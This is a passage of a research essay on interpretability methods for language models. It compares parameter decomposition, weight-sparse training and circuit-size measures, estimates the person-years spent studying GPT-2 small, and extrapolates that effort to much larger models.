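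## Decomposing weights and training simpler models

Even an accurate sparse autoencoder may not use the same units as the model, so some researchers work with the weights instead. One method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights of a trained model into simple parts. Another is to train a new model with most of its weights at zero, which leaves less to explain.

### Splitting a model into parts

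Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most ambitious decomposition so far, of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model's residual stream and MLPs are as wide as GPT-2 small's, but its layers contain only 28 million weights, a third as many.

Each part belongs to one weight matrix. It detects a single direction v in the matrix's input x and writes a single direction u:

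output of the part = (v · x) × u

A good decomposition has to meet four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the model needs only a few of them.
3. On that input, a researcher can remove the other parts in any combination, fully or partially, without changing the output.
4. Each part is simple.

Being able to remove the unnecessary parts in any combination is the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose part A raises the score of "cat" by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be unnecessary under a weaker test. Under Goodfire's rule they are necessary, because removing only A changes the prediction.

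The rule also excludes lookup tables that imitate the model without explaining it. Someone could invent a separate part for every text in the training data and choose its values so that it gives the right output on that text. With only the matching part switched on, the result would imitate the model perfectly, but it would have no connection to how the model works. It fails Goodfire's rule because the parts for the other texts can stay on as well, and they would make the output wrong.

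To find real parts, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate how important each part is at each token position, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each part by a strength between its importance and 1, and penalize any change in the model's predictions. A part with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. They draw some strengths at random and find others through an adversarial search for the values that change the predictions most. Further penalties keep the importance estimates low and discourage parts that matter on too many inputs.

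The team allowed for 38,912 parts, but the finished decomposition uses about 10,000. At an average position, about 2% of these (205) are important. The decomposition leaves out the embeddings, which hold over half of the model's parameters. The 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so the decomposition is about as large as the 28 million weights it describes. But a reader needs only a small fraction of it for any one prediction.

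### One decomposition, very different scores

Bushnaq and colleagues report compute recovered, the share of the original training at which the model was already as good as its replacement.

| What stays on | Loss | Compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, plus a random amount of every other part | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
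| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When all parts are on, the test checks only whether they add up to the original weights. The score is 82% rather than 100% because these tests leave out a small remainder that the parts don't capture.

In the random test, an unimportant part stays on at about half strength on average, which hides some of the errors in the importance estimates. Those errors have their full effect when only the important parts remain, so the scores of 8% to 12% are the relevant test of whether a couple of hundred parts account for a prediction.

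Small differences in loss matter a lot here because a gap of 0.01 corresponds to 18% of the compute. Even the worst result in the table would recover 96% of the loss on a scale where uniform guessing scores 0%.

These scores don't reflect the worst case. After 20 steps of adversarial search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83. Tokens that the original model expects then typically get about 44% of their original probability. After 160 steps the divergence is 25, compared with about 8 for uniform guessing, so some combinations of these parts are essential to the model.

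Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such search, because a search can exploit random interference between parts the model doesn't use. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough. Their concern is fair, but a complete explanation should hold under every removal it permits. This one recovers little of the compute even in the milder tests.

The team compares its 8% to 27% with the 10% that a dictionary achieved on one layer of GPT-4. The team's decomposition covers every layer, but of a model so much smaller than GPT-4 that the comparison is weak evidence for the method. Tests against transcoders on the same model are more informative. When the team trained each method in its usual way, the decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active units. It had no such advantage when both methods had the same training objective, although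 the transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

Goodfire's method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the method used about the same number of them. Transcoders, by contrast, kept splitting their entries into narrower ones as they got larger.

### Six parts or 150

A language model labelled the parts, which scored similarly to transcoders on a test of how consistent their activating texts are. The most useful results concern attention, where dictionaries had struggled with behaviour that several heads share. In layer 1 of Goodfire's model, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention. The researchers could therefore trace the pattern to specific weights,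 even though no single head produced it.

They also traced why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 59%, and six parts are enough to raise this to 90%. The parts form two routes:

- Four parts carry information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost".
- Two parts respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

The explanation is easy to follow, and the same six parts predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But the probability of "her" falls below 0.05% when an adversarial search chooses which of the other parts to leave on. The six parts promote the right word but don't suppress the computations that lead to other words.

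When Bushnaq and colleagues required the circuit to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 parts, and the search could still lower the probability to 44%. They did not try to explain all 150 parts, so for most of this computation they have only a list of parts and approximate labels.

Their diagrams also show only how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt. The diagrams leave out how the parts combine inside the neurons' activation functions, so a reader could not use them to calculate the model's output. The team calls its explanations incomplete for this reason.

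As another test of understanding, the researchers edited one part by hand to make the model turn all emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the task.

### Attempts on GPT-2 small

An earlier version of Goodfire's method, without the adversarial search, was tried on a single layer of GPT-2 small. There seems to be no published decomposition of the whole model that aims to meet all four requirements.

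The closest attempt, from August 2026, has different aims. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The method doesn't require that only a few units matter on each input, or test whether the others can be removed in any combination. It also makes the units simple in terms of the stream's individual coordinates, which in principle have no special meaning.

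Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small but left the embeddings and normalization unchanged. The new matrices have 26.8 million nonzero weights, 68% fewer than the originals. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after further training of the nonzero weights. Because that training optimized text prediction rather than similarity to GPT-2 small, the improved version may work somewhat differently from the original.

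Circuits built from these units performed well on four tasks, including identifying indirect objects and predicting later years. Yan and colleagues examined six of the 9,208 units in the MLP output matrices, all from a circuit for predicting later years. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. For almost the whole model, they have produced simpler connections but have not explained what those connections compute.

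They also tried Goodfire's method on one MLP matrix in layer 8, but could not get its loss close enough to the other methods' to compare circuits fairly. This isn't strong evidence that the method would fail on GPT-2 small, because they were testing a rival method that its developers had not tuned for this model.

### Training with most weights at zero

If a trained model is too complex to take apart, researchers can train a simpler one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models similar in design to GPT-2. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a person has a realistic chance of following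 them.

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer with a typical probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where they read from or write to the stream) and 9 connections. It works as follows:

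1. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The circuit covers every step from the input to the answer, including the MLP. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore hopeful that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

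Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high enough average as a sign of a nested list. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model does make mistakes on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new failure like this is much better evidence of understanding a circuit than reproducing the model's correct answers.

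The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, however. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the less important parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, each in about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. It did not explain the rest of any model.

### What the simplicity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. They have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

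In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares these circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. He writes that his team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, while the older circuit has over two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and doesn't explain the MLPs. He calls the new circuits "orders of magnitude simpler".

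Several differences affect that comparison. The tasks differ, and Wang and colleagues never tried to find out how many of the 1,664 channels in the 26 heads matter. Gao and colleagues give a fairer estimate of what sparse training achieves. They searched for circuits in ordinary and sparse models with the same loss, using the same tasks and method, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

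Gao also acknowledges that his team trained new models instead of explaining existing ones, though he guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. As a preliminary way of doing this, the team trains a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. In one test, the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to a four-layer ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. This links one signal in the two models but doesn't show that they compute it in the same way.

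Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections in a sparse model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in its best circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), however, reports that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights have a clear meaning, far more than in ordinary models. These findings are compatible, since many other weights can still be unexplained. Knowing what individual weights mean would also not explain how they work together.

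Sparse weights don't guarantee useful circuits either. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse version of GPT-2 small from scratch and reached a loss of 3.45. On the indirect-object task, removing the circuits they found barely affected the model's preference for the right answer, or even increased it. But they switched off the limit on active neurons that is part of Gao and colleagues' method, so their result may not apply to that method.

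### Small circuits in an ordinary model

Circuits can also look small in an ordinary model, depending on how researchers count. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 small, five of which reached normal quality. Oskin did not enforce sparsity and read the models directly, without training a dictionary or a decomposition.

The analysis counts individual neurons and attention channels, 46,080 in total, and calculates how much each directly adds to the score of the predicted token:

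contribution = activation × (direction written · direction that raises the token's score)

Contributions can be negative, and most of them cancel out. Suppose some components raise a token's score by a total of 210 and others lower it by 200, for a net of 10. Oskin counts how many of the largest positive contributions it takes to reach 90% of the net, which is 9 in this example. A typical prediction takes 53. If the signs were ignored, the total in this example would be 410, and reaching 90% of such a total would take about 24,000 components, over half of all the components.

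Oskin defends the smaller count by arguing that the negative contributions are not organized to suppress the answer. Much of what a layer does also looks routine, since a fixed linear function of the layer's input accounts for about 74% of what it adds to the stream. Counting the net is a sensible way to find the components that favour a particular word, but a complete explanation would also have to include why the thousands of other contributions cancel so closely.

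Two further tests change the model directly. Removing the 13 largest contributors is typically enough to change the prediction. Keeping only 8 well-chosen components and setting all others at that position to zero typically preserves it. Eight randomly chosen components never preserved it in 115 predictions. However, the model still processes the rest of the text normally, and the search for the eight components uses the right answer at every step.

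The set of eight components isn't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, the new set overlapped with the old one in most cases, but in a fifth of cases they had no components in common. Each set is one way to produce the token, but the intact model may do it differently.

Oskin could name what 48% of the components write, usually a group of grammatically related tokens such as first names or units of measurement. Most of these components are in later layers. It is harder to name what activates a neuron, because about three quarters of a typical neuron's input comes from information that doesn't correspond to any group of tokens in the vocabulary.

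Oskin also trained variants with different activation functions. Replacing GELU with a function that always increases with its input, such as a sigmoid, made it easier to tell from a neuron's weights which tokens activate it. But such a neuron is never completely off, so editing it affects every text.

The worst of the eight training runs produced a model that predicts text badly but looked the easiest to interpret, with a single component accounting for 90% of the net score. Simplicity is therefore not a reliable sign that researchers have discovered how a capable model works.

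### What the circuit sizes measure

The table compares the smallest circuits from each study with the 2022 indirect-object circuit. The counts use different units, and none covers a whole model.

| Study | Behaviour | Size | What happens to everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small | Choosing between two names | 26 heads | Other heads take average values from similar prompts; MLPs run normally |
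| Bushnaq and colleagues | Predicting "her" | 6 parts | Other parts are off |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Predicting "her" | 150 parts | A search chooses the most harmful strengths for the other parts |
| Gao and colleagues | Closing a quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 connections | Other nodes take average values from all the training data |
| Oskin | A typical confident prediction | 8 neurons and channels | Other components at that position are off |

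The two counts for "her" come from the same model and the same decomposition, so the difference between 6 and 150 is entirely due to the test. Like the six-part circuit, Oskin's sets of eight are enough to produce the right word when the other components are off. There seem to be no published results on whether they still do so when an adversarial search can switch some of those components back on. Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits severely damages performance, but they say that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, which they have not done.

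## How much work has gone into GPT-2 small

Researchers have studied GPT-2 small for about five years and can account for most of the direct effect of one attention head. Either the model is very hard to explain or few people have seriously tried to explain all of it. Telling which is true requires an estimate of how much work has gone into the model, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Papers and person-years

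There seems to be no published count of papers on GPT-2 small either. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) lists 184 papers on the internals of openly available transformers, drawn from the citations of another survey. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) counts 477 papers in the interpretability track of ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, out of about 7,000 papers. Neither number is specific to GPT-2 small, and the conference count excludes the best-known study of the model, the indirect-object paper, which Wang and colleagues presented elsewhere.

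At least 25 published studies examine GPT-2 small, or close copies of it, in some detail. Several have a single author, and the indirect-object paper has five. Authors rarely report how long their work took. One exception is Nanda and colleagues, who reported spending six or seven person-months on a failed attempt to explain how a larger model recalls facts.

The table builds a low and a high estimate from these figures. Most of the assumptions are guesses.

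| Assumption | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies that use GPT-2 small | 25 | 180 |
| Work per study | 5 person-months | 12 person-months |
| Share of that work spent on GPT-2 small | All | Half |
| Abandoned projects, software and training | None | As much again |
| Total | About 10 person-years | About 180 person-years |

The 180 studies in the high estimate are about 60 of the 184 papers, assuming a third of them use GPT-2 small, plus an assumed 120 published since. Twelve person-months would be three authors working full time for four months. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out failed projects. The high estimate could be too high or too low, because nobody has checked what share of the literature uses this model.

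Short training programmes probably add little to the total. Redwood Research ran a month-long programme called REMIX in the winter of 2022–23, in which participants used causal scrubbing to test explanations of model behaviours. Even 40 participants (an assumed number) would have contributed only about three person-years, and some may have worked on other models.

### A ratio of 50,000 to 1

The only published calculation of this kind seems to be about an image classifier. It appears in the comments on Daniel Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), which argues that developers should understand the mechanisms of AI systems well enough to recognize dangerous ones before deploying them. Rohin Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought this would be far too expensive. He suggested that even if research on the problem went perfectly, a system that people understood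 might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't.

Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too much. But if Shah's figure came from OpenAI's work on image recognition, Filan thought it was too high, because that work had also taught researchers what to look for. Shah replied that he had made the number up, and that an estimate from existing work would be much higher:

10 person-years × $250,000 = $2.5 million

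$2.5 million / $50 to train the classifier = 50,000

He then considered several costs that the $50 leaves out:

- Including the time of the researchers who train the system would lower the ratio by a factor of two at most, because he expected computing to soon cost more than researchers.
- Less efficient software would make training more expensive, but he didn't think this should count. Developers of expensive systems would already have made their software efficient.
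- Trying out different training settings would also lower the ratio by no more than a factor of two.
- Collecting the data could matter more, and he suggested a factor of ten.

At their largest, these adjustments together reduce the ratio to 50,000 / (2 × 2 × 10) = 1,250, which is still more than ten times the figure Shah made up.

His calculation also leaves out a reason to raise the ratio. Shah thought the researchers were only "maybe getting close" to understanding the classifier, so the ten person-years of work, a figure that was itself a guess, had not produced a complete explanation.

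### The same ratio for GPT-2 small

The best-known training costs for GPT-2 are for its largest version, which has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who puts the original cost at about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026 Karpathy could spend about $73 to train a model that scored slightly higher than the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

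Karpathy's software could train a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, using 10 billion tokens of text (Willison, 2024). The original cost is harder to establish. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on the same amount of text as the larger model, it would have cost about a twelfth of the larger model's $43,000, or roughly $3,500.

The table divides the cost of studying GPT-2 small by each of these training costs, using Shah's $250,000 per person-year.

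| Cost of training GPT-2 small | Ratio for 10 person-years ($2.5 million) | Ratio for 180 person-years ($45 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20, in 2024 | 125,000 | 2,250,000 |
| $3,500, in 2019 (estimated) | About 700 | About 13,000 |

The $20 figure is closer to Shah's method, because he used the price of an efficient training run. Using that figure, researchers have already spent 2.5 to 45 times as much on GPT-2 small, relative to training cost, as Shah estimated for the image classifier.

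But the ratio is a poor measure of how hard a model is to explain. Karpathy's figures imply that training became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, which alone would raise the ratio about 600-fold without the model becoming any harder to explain. The ratio also counts all of researchers' spending so far, so it will rise for as long as they continue, whether or not they make progress. And it includes a lot of work that nobody meant as a step towards a complete explanation.

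### What researchers were trying to explain

Most of the work on GPT-2 small has been about selected behaviours. Shortly before the indirect-object paper came out, Redwood asked the public for more of them in *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2 small*. It was considering a large expansion of this research and needed many more behaviours to investigate. One example was completing acronyms, as when the model continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". Studying more behaviours would have produced more circuits, but explaining the whole model would also have required a list of everything it does.

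Later researchers often returned to behaviours that others had already explained. At least ten of the 25 studies use the indirect-object task. Goodfire chose the greater-than task to test its cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small because the task already had a well-characterized circuit. This is a sensible way to test a method, since results are easier to judge when the answer is partly known, but it reveals less about the model than the same effort on an unexplained behaviour would.

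Far fewer projects covered a whole layer or more. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads, Bloom trained dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer, and Yan and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices. Balogh tried to describe the last MLP, and one researcher worked through layer 0 by hand. If each of these five projects took five person-months, together they took about two person-years. Even these projects mostly aimed for less than a complete explanation. Yan and colleagues, for example, wanted circuits that were easier to extract. The layer-0 project was probably the most direct attempt to explain everything it examined, but it stopped before the first MLP.

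ARC thinks researchers who want complete explanations have put too little work into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding extremely complex ones. By ARC's standard, even GPT-2 small is a bad place to start, because ARC's own test networks are far smaller. ARC expects that nobody will be able to fully explain a network with billions of parameters until explaining networks with a few hundred is fairly easy.

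ARC wants other researchers to work on its networks, so it isn't a neutral judge of where they should spend their time. But Filan had made a similar complaint in 2020, writing that nobody really knew how hard it was to understand a network's mechanisms because most people didn't seem very interested in trying. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was still proposing a new research lab that would fully explain one-layer models, then two-layer models, then four-layer models.

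### Why so few people tried

According to ARC, one likely reason is confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. Researchers can't easily work towards a complete explanation if they don't agree on how to recognize one.

Leo Gao also blames the weak incentive to use strict tests, and thinks the field should give much more credit for rigour. The same incentives probably also discourage complete coverage, because a paper that explains a fortieth attention head by the same method as the first is less novel and may be hard to publish.

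Researchers have also moved to larger models and more practical goals. Gao says Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to frontier models. Nanda had given up on full reverse engineering by mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an outsider's account of the change. In this account, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and different teams got different results from the same model, so researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything.

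But the move to larger models can't be the whole reason. *NNsight and NDIF* finds that the size gap between the models researchers study and the larger ones developers release openly grew from 2.7 times in 2019–2020 to 10.3 times in 2024. Many researchers were therefore still using relatively small models, and could have tried to explain one completely.

"Years of study" therefore overstates how much people have tried to explain GPT-2 small. Five years have passed, but perhaps only two person-years went into projects that covered a whole layer or more, and most of those projects did not try to explain everything they covered. The failure to explain the whole model is weaker evidence that the task is hard than it would be if a large team had spent five years trying to do so.

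It is still some evidence, because people also stopped trying when their results were poor. Redwood had the staff, a strict test and a plan to expand, and gave up interpretability within months of seeing its scores. Nanda and colleagues ended their work on facts because they were stuck. More people would probably have continued if early attempts had gone well, so the difficulty is part of the reason so little effort has been made, though nobody can say how large a part.

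### Why there is no curve of progress against effort

Drawing such a curve requires knowing how much work researchers had done by several dates and how much of the model they could explain at each. Even today, the amount of work is uncertain by a factor of almost twenty. There is no data on how much of the model they could explain, because nobody has published a score for a human-readable explanation of the whole model.

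The existing scores measure different things. The indirect-object circuit scored 87% on one task, the account of head 10.7 scored 77%, and Goodfire's transcoder scored 59% when used in place of every MLP. The scores decline in order of publication even though the later researchers had better tools, but those researchers also attempted harder tests.

A single strict test would make the scores comparable but wouldn't help much yet. If Gao is right that every technique still scores zero on the strictest tests, the curve would be flat and wouldn't show whether researchers were close to a first success or had made no progress.

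Person-years are also an unstable measure of effort. Filan and Shah expected later explanations to take less work because researchers would have learned from earlier ones. Gao and colleagues could interpret a circuit in a weight-sparse model in about a day, but only after they had developed a way to train models with such simple circuits. It isn't obvious how much of that earlier work to count towards each circuit. Also, much of the work that made GPT-2 small easier to study was done on other models.

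Automation makes the effort even harder to count. In 2023, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A person spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 25 years of full-time work. Most of the labels were poor, so counting them as 25 person-years would greatly exaggerate what the project achieved, but counting only the researchers' time would miss most of the labelling. A commenter who defended Gao's ambitions argued that a research programme is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten more years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI help. If AI systems take over much of the work, the person-years spent so far will be a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

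## Which measure of size to extrapolate by

To extrapolate from GPT-2 small to a larger model, we have to decide which measure of size the work of explanation grows with. The choice makes a large difference for Mistral Large 4, which Mistral previewed in October 2026. Mistral (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active on any one token. (Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported about 49 billion active for the preview.) GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so Mistral Large 4 is about 8,400 times as large by total parameters, or 420 times as large by active parameters.

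Suppose that effort grows as some power a of size:

effort for the larger model = effort for GPT-2 small × (larger size / size of GPT-2 small)^a

A model twice as large takes twice the effort if a is 1, 1.4 times the effort if a is 0.5, and four times if a is 2. The work on GPT-2 small so far has taken very roughly 10 to 180 person-years, and the table uses a figure of 20.

| Exponent a | Person-years, by total parameters | Person-years, by active parameters |
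| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 410 |
| 1 | 170,000 | 8,400 |
| 2 | 1.4 billion | 3.5 million |

The largest figure would require about one in six people alive to work for a year, while a big research institute could do the work for the smallest. The starting figure of 20 person-years is a lower bound, because that much work has not produced a complete explanation of GPT-2 small. If a complete explanation took 200 person-years, every number in the table would be ten times higher.

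Nobody has measured a, and its value depends on which measure of size goes into the formula. There are at least nine candidates.

### Total parameters

Parameters are easy to count, and developers of open models publish the number. Extrapolating by parameter count assumes that every weight adds about the same amount of reverse-engineering work.

The tiny networks are the best counterexample to extrapolating by parameter count. Researchers can explain most of a modular addition network with about 227,000 parameters, but ARC has not managed to explain a network with only 432. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, a helix describes the 786,432 parameters of the position embeddings fairly well, but researchers still can't say exactly when attention head 10.7, which has a quarter as many, will act.

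### Parameters active on each token

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many layers of such a model have a set of smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Anyone who extrapolates by active parameters, the ones used for a given token, assumes that the effort of reverse engineering depends on what the model computes for each token.

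"Active" can mean several things. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses a narrow definition:

active parameters = the sum over experts of (weights in the expert × share of tokens sent to it)

This leaves out attention, embeddings and any experts that process every token. A count for the full model would include them, so two published figures may not be comparable.

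The same paper discusses a good counterexample, a pruning method that removes 16 of the 64 experts in each such layer of GLM-4.7-Flash. Each token still goes to the same number of full-sized experts, so the active count doesn't change, but there are a quarter fewer experts to explain. A complete explanation has to cover every expert, because an expert that is not used for one token will be used for another.

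There is a little evidence on how mixture-of-experts models compare with ordinary, or dense, ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell whether statements are true. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was 0.044. The trend for dense models of the same family predicts 0.028 at its total size of 34.7 billion parameters and 0.089 at its active size of 3 billion. If the trend is a straight line on logarithmic axes, this model is as easy to probe as a dense one with about 13 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 15 billion for Gemma-4 26B-A4B, which has 25.8 billion parameters in total and 4 billion active.

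Both are closer to the total parameter count than to the active count, which favours extrapolating by total parameters. But the probes test only one property, and their error falls as models grow, so on this evidence larger models are easier to read. Detecting whether a model represents a statement as true is a much smaller task than explaining how it does so.

### Neurons and heads

Counting neurons and heads assumes that each is a separate item of work. The count grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Doubling both the width and the depth of a model gives its layers eight times as many weights but only four times as many neurons, so the number of neurons grows as the number of parameters to the power 2/3.

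Real models come close to this. Oskin counts individual neurons and attention channels in twelve released models, and finds 46,080 in GPT-2 small and 630,784 in the largest, which has about 7 billion parameters. The largest model has 14 times as many of these units as GPT-2 small and about 56 times as many parameters, so the number of units grows roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.65. If effort grew in proportion to the number of units, a would be about 0.65 when measured by parameters, and the estimate for Mistral Large 4 in the first table would be about 7,100 person-years. However, the trend comes from dense models, and a model with many experts may not follow it.

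This measure doesn't account for the fact that most units have several roles. GPT-4 was able to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but most of the labels were poor.

### Features

If a model stores its concepts as features in superposition, the number of features may be a better measure of the work needed to reverse engineer it. Researchers estimate this number by training sparse autoencoders of different sizes and looking at how the reconstruction improves.

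Gao and colleagues did this for a series of models that share GPT-4's design. With the number of active entries fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced their error less. This is the most direct evidence that larger models have more features, but Gao and colleagues give no formula linking dictionary size to model size. Fixing the number of active entries may also exaggerate the trend, since a larger model probably uses more features at once.

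Their formula for GPT-4 itself shows how slowly larger dictionaries pay off. For a dictionary with n entries, of which 128 are active, it comes to

error ≈ 2.1 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18

With 16 million entries, the first term is about 0.05. Halving it takes 23 times as many entries, or about 370 million, and lowers the total error only from 0.23 to 0.20. No dictionary size removes the second term. As *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula at a single layer, so it may not hold throughout a model.

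Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on its middle layer:

| Entries | Dead entries | Live entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the training loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used. However, Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so we can't use this result to work out how the number of features depends on the number of parameters. They also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. The number of features therefore depends on how rare a concept has to be before researchers may leave it out.

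OpenAI suggested in 2024 that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. At ten minutes each, a billion features would take a person about 83,000 years of full-time work. The 295,000 entries in the residual stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small would take 25 years at the same rate, more than the 20 person-years assumed above for everything.

These totals could be far too high if people can describe features in groups. Anthropic reports that features with similar directions often have related meanings. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is near features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake. The best counterexample to counting features is in GPT-2 small, where a single rule can cover 117 entries for induction by one attention head.

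Feature splitting also makes the count depend on the method. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. It trained dictionaries of increasing size on small networks whose tasks limit how many meaningful features there can be. The number of features levelled off with a strong enough sparsity penalty but kept growing with a weak one. The paper concludes that absolute counts depend on the settings, but that counts from identical settings are still comparable. Comparable counts would be enough for an extrapolation, because the formula needs only the ratio between two models. But the evidence comes from networks with 64 hidden neurons, and nobody knows whether the same settings suit both GPT-2 small and a model thousands of times larger.

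*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gives a reason for doubt. In its main experiments, larger dictionaries stopped helping at about 60 times the width of the residual stream. For TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, a preliminary test gave good results at 5 times the width. The comparison is loose because larger dictionaries might have improved the TinyStories-1M results further.

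Larger dictionaries are better in some ways and worse in others. *SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries. The larger ones generally recovered more of the loss and had entries that were easier to interpret. But in most designs, specific entries took over more of the role of general ones, and it became harder to remove an unwanted association by switching off a few entries. Researchers who use different tests to choose the dictionary size may therefore get different numbers of features.

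### Interactions between features

A list of features leaves out how they affect each other. If the work consists of explaining these interactions, it could grow much faster than the list. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the pairs. One dictionary of 24,576 entries has about 302 million pairs. This is the usual reason for considering an exponent of 2.

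Transcoders can measure these interactions, but most pairs of components probably don't matter. According to Oskin, about 20 upstream components supply most of the net input to a typical component in GPT-2 small, and about 24 do in Llama-3.2 1B, which is about ten times larger. If that number stays low, the number of important interactions grows only about as fast as the number of components.

This is the best counterexample to the quadratic estimate, but it has two weaknesses. The number varies from 16 to 119 across models. It also counts net contributions, and in the model that Oskin studied most closely, ignoring the signs raises the count from about a dozen to many thousands. Most of those inputs cancel out, but a complete explanation has to account for them. The 302 million pairs are therefore an upper bound, and a dozen or two inputs per component is probably too low.

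### Training compute

Effort might instead grow with the compute used in training, if more optimization produces more structure to explain. Shah used this measure to compare the cost of understanding an image classifier with the cost of training it. For language models, a standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text, but developers of commercial models often publish neither the parameter count nor the token count.

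The choice of measure also changes what the exponent means. If developers increase training text in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so effort that is proportional to parameters grows only as the square root of compute. Someone who reads "a = 0.5" needs to know whether the exponent applies to parameters or compute.

More training compute can make a network easier to explain, as it did in grokking. The modular addition network memorized its training examples first and learned its rotation method only long afterward.

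### Stored information

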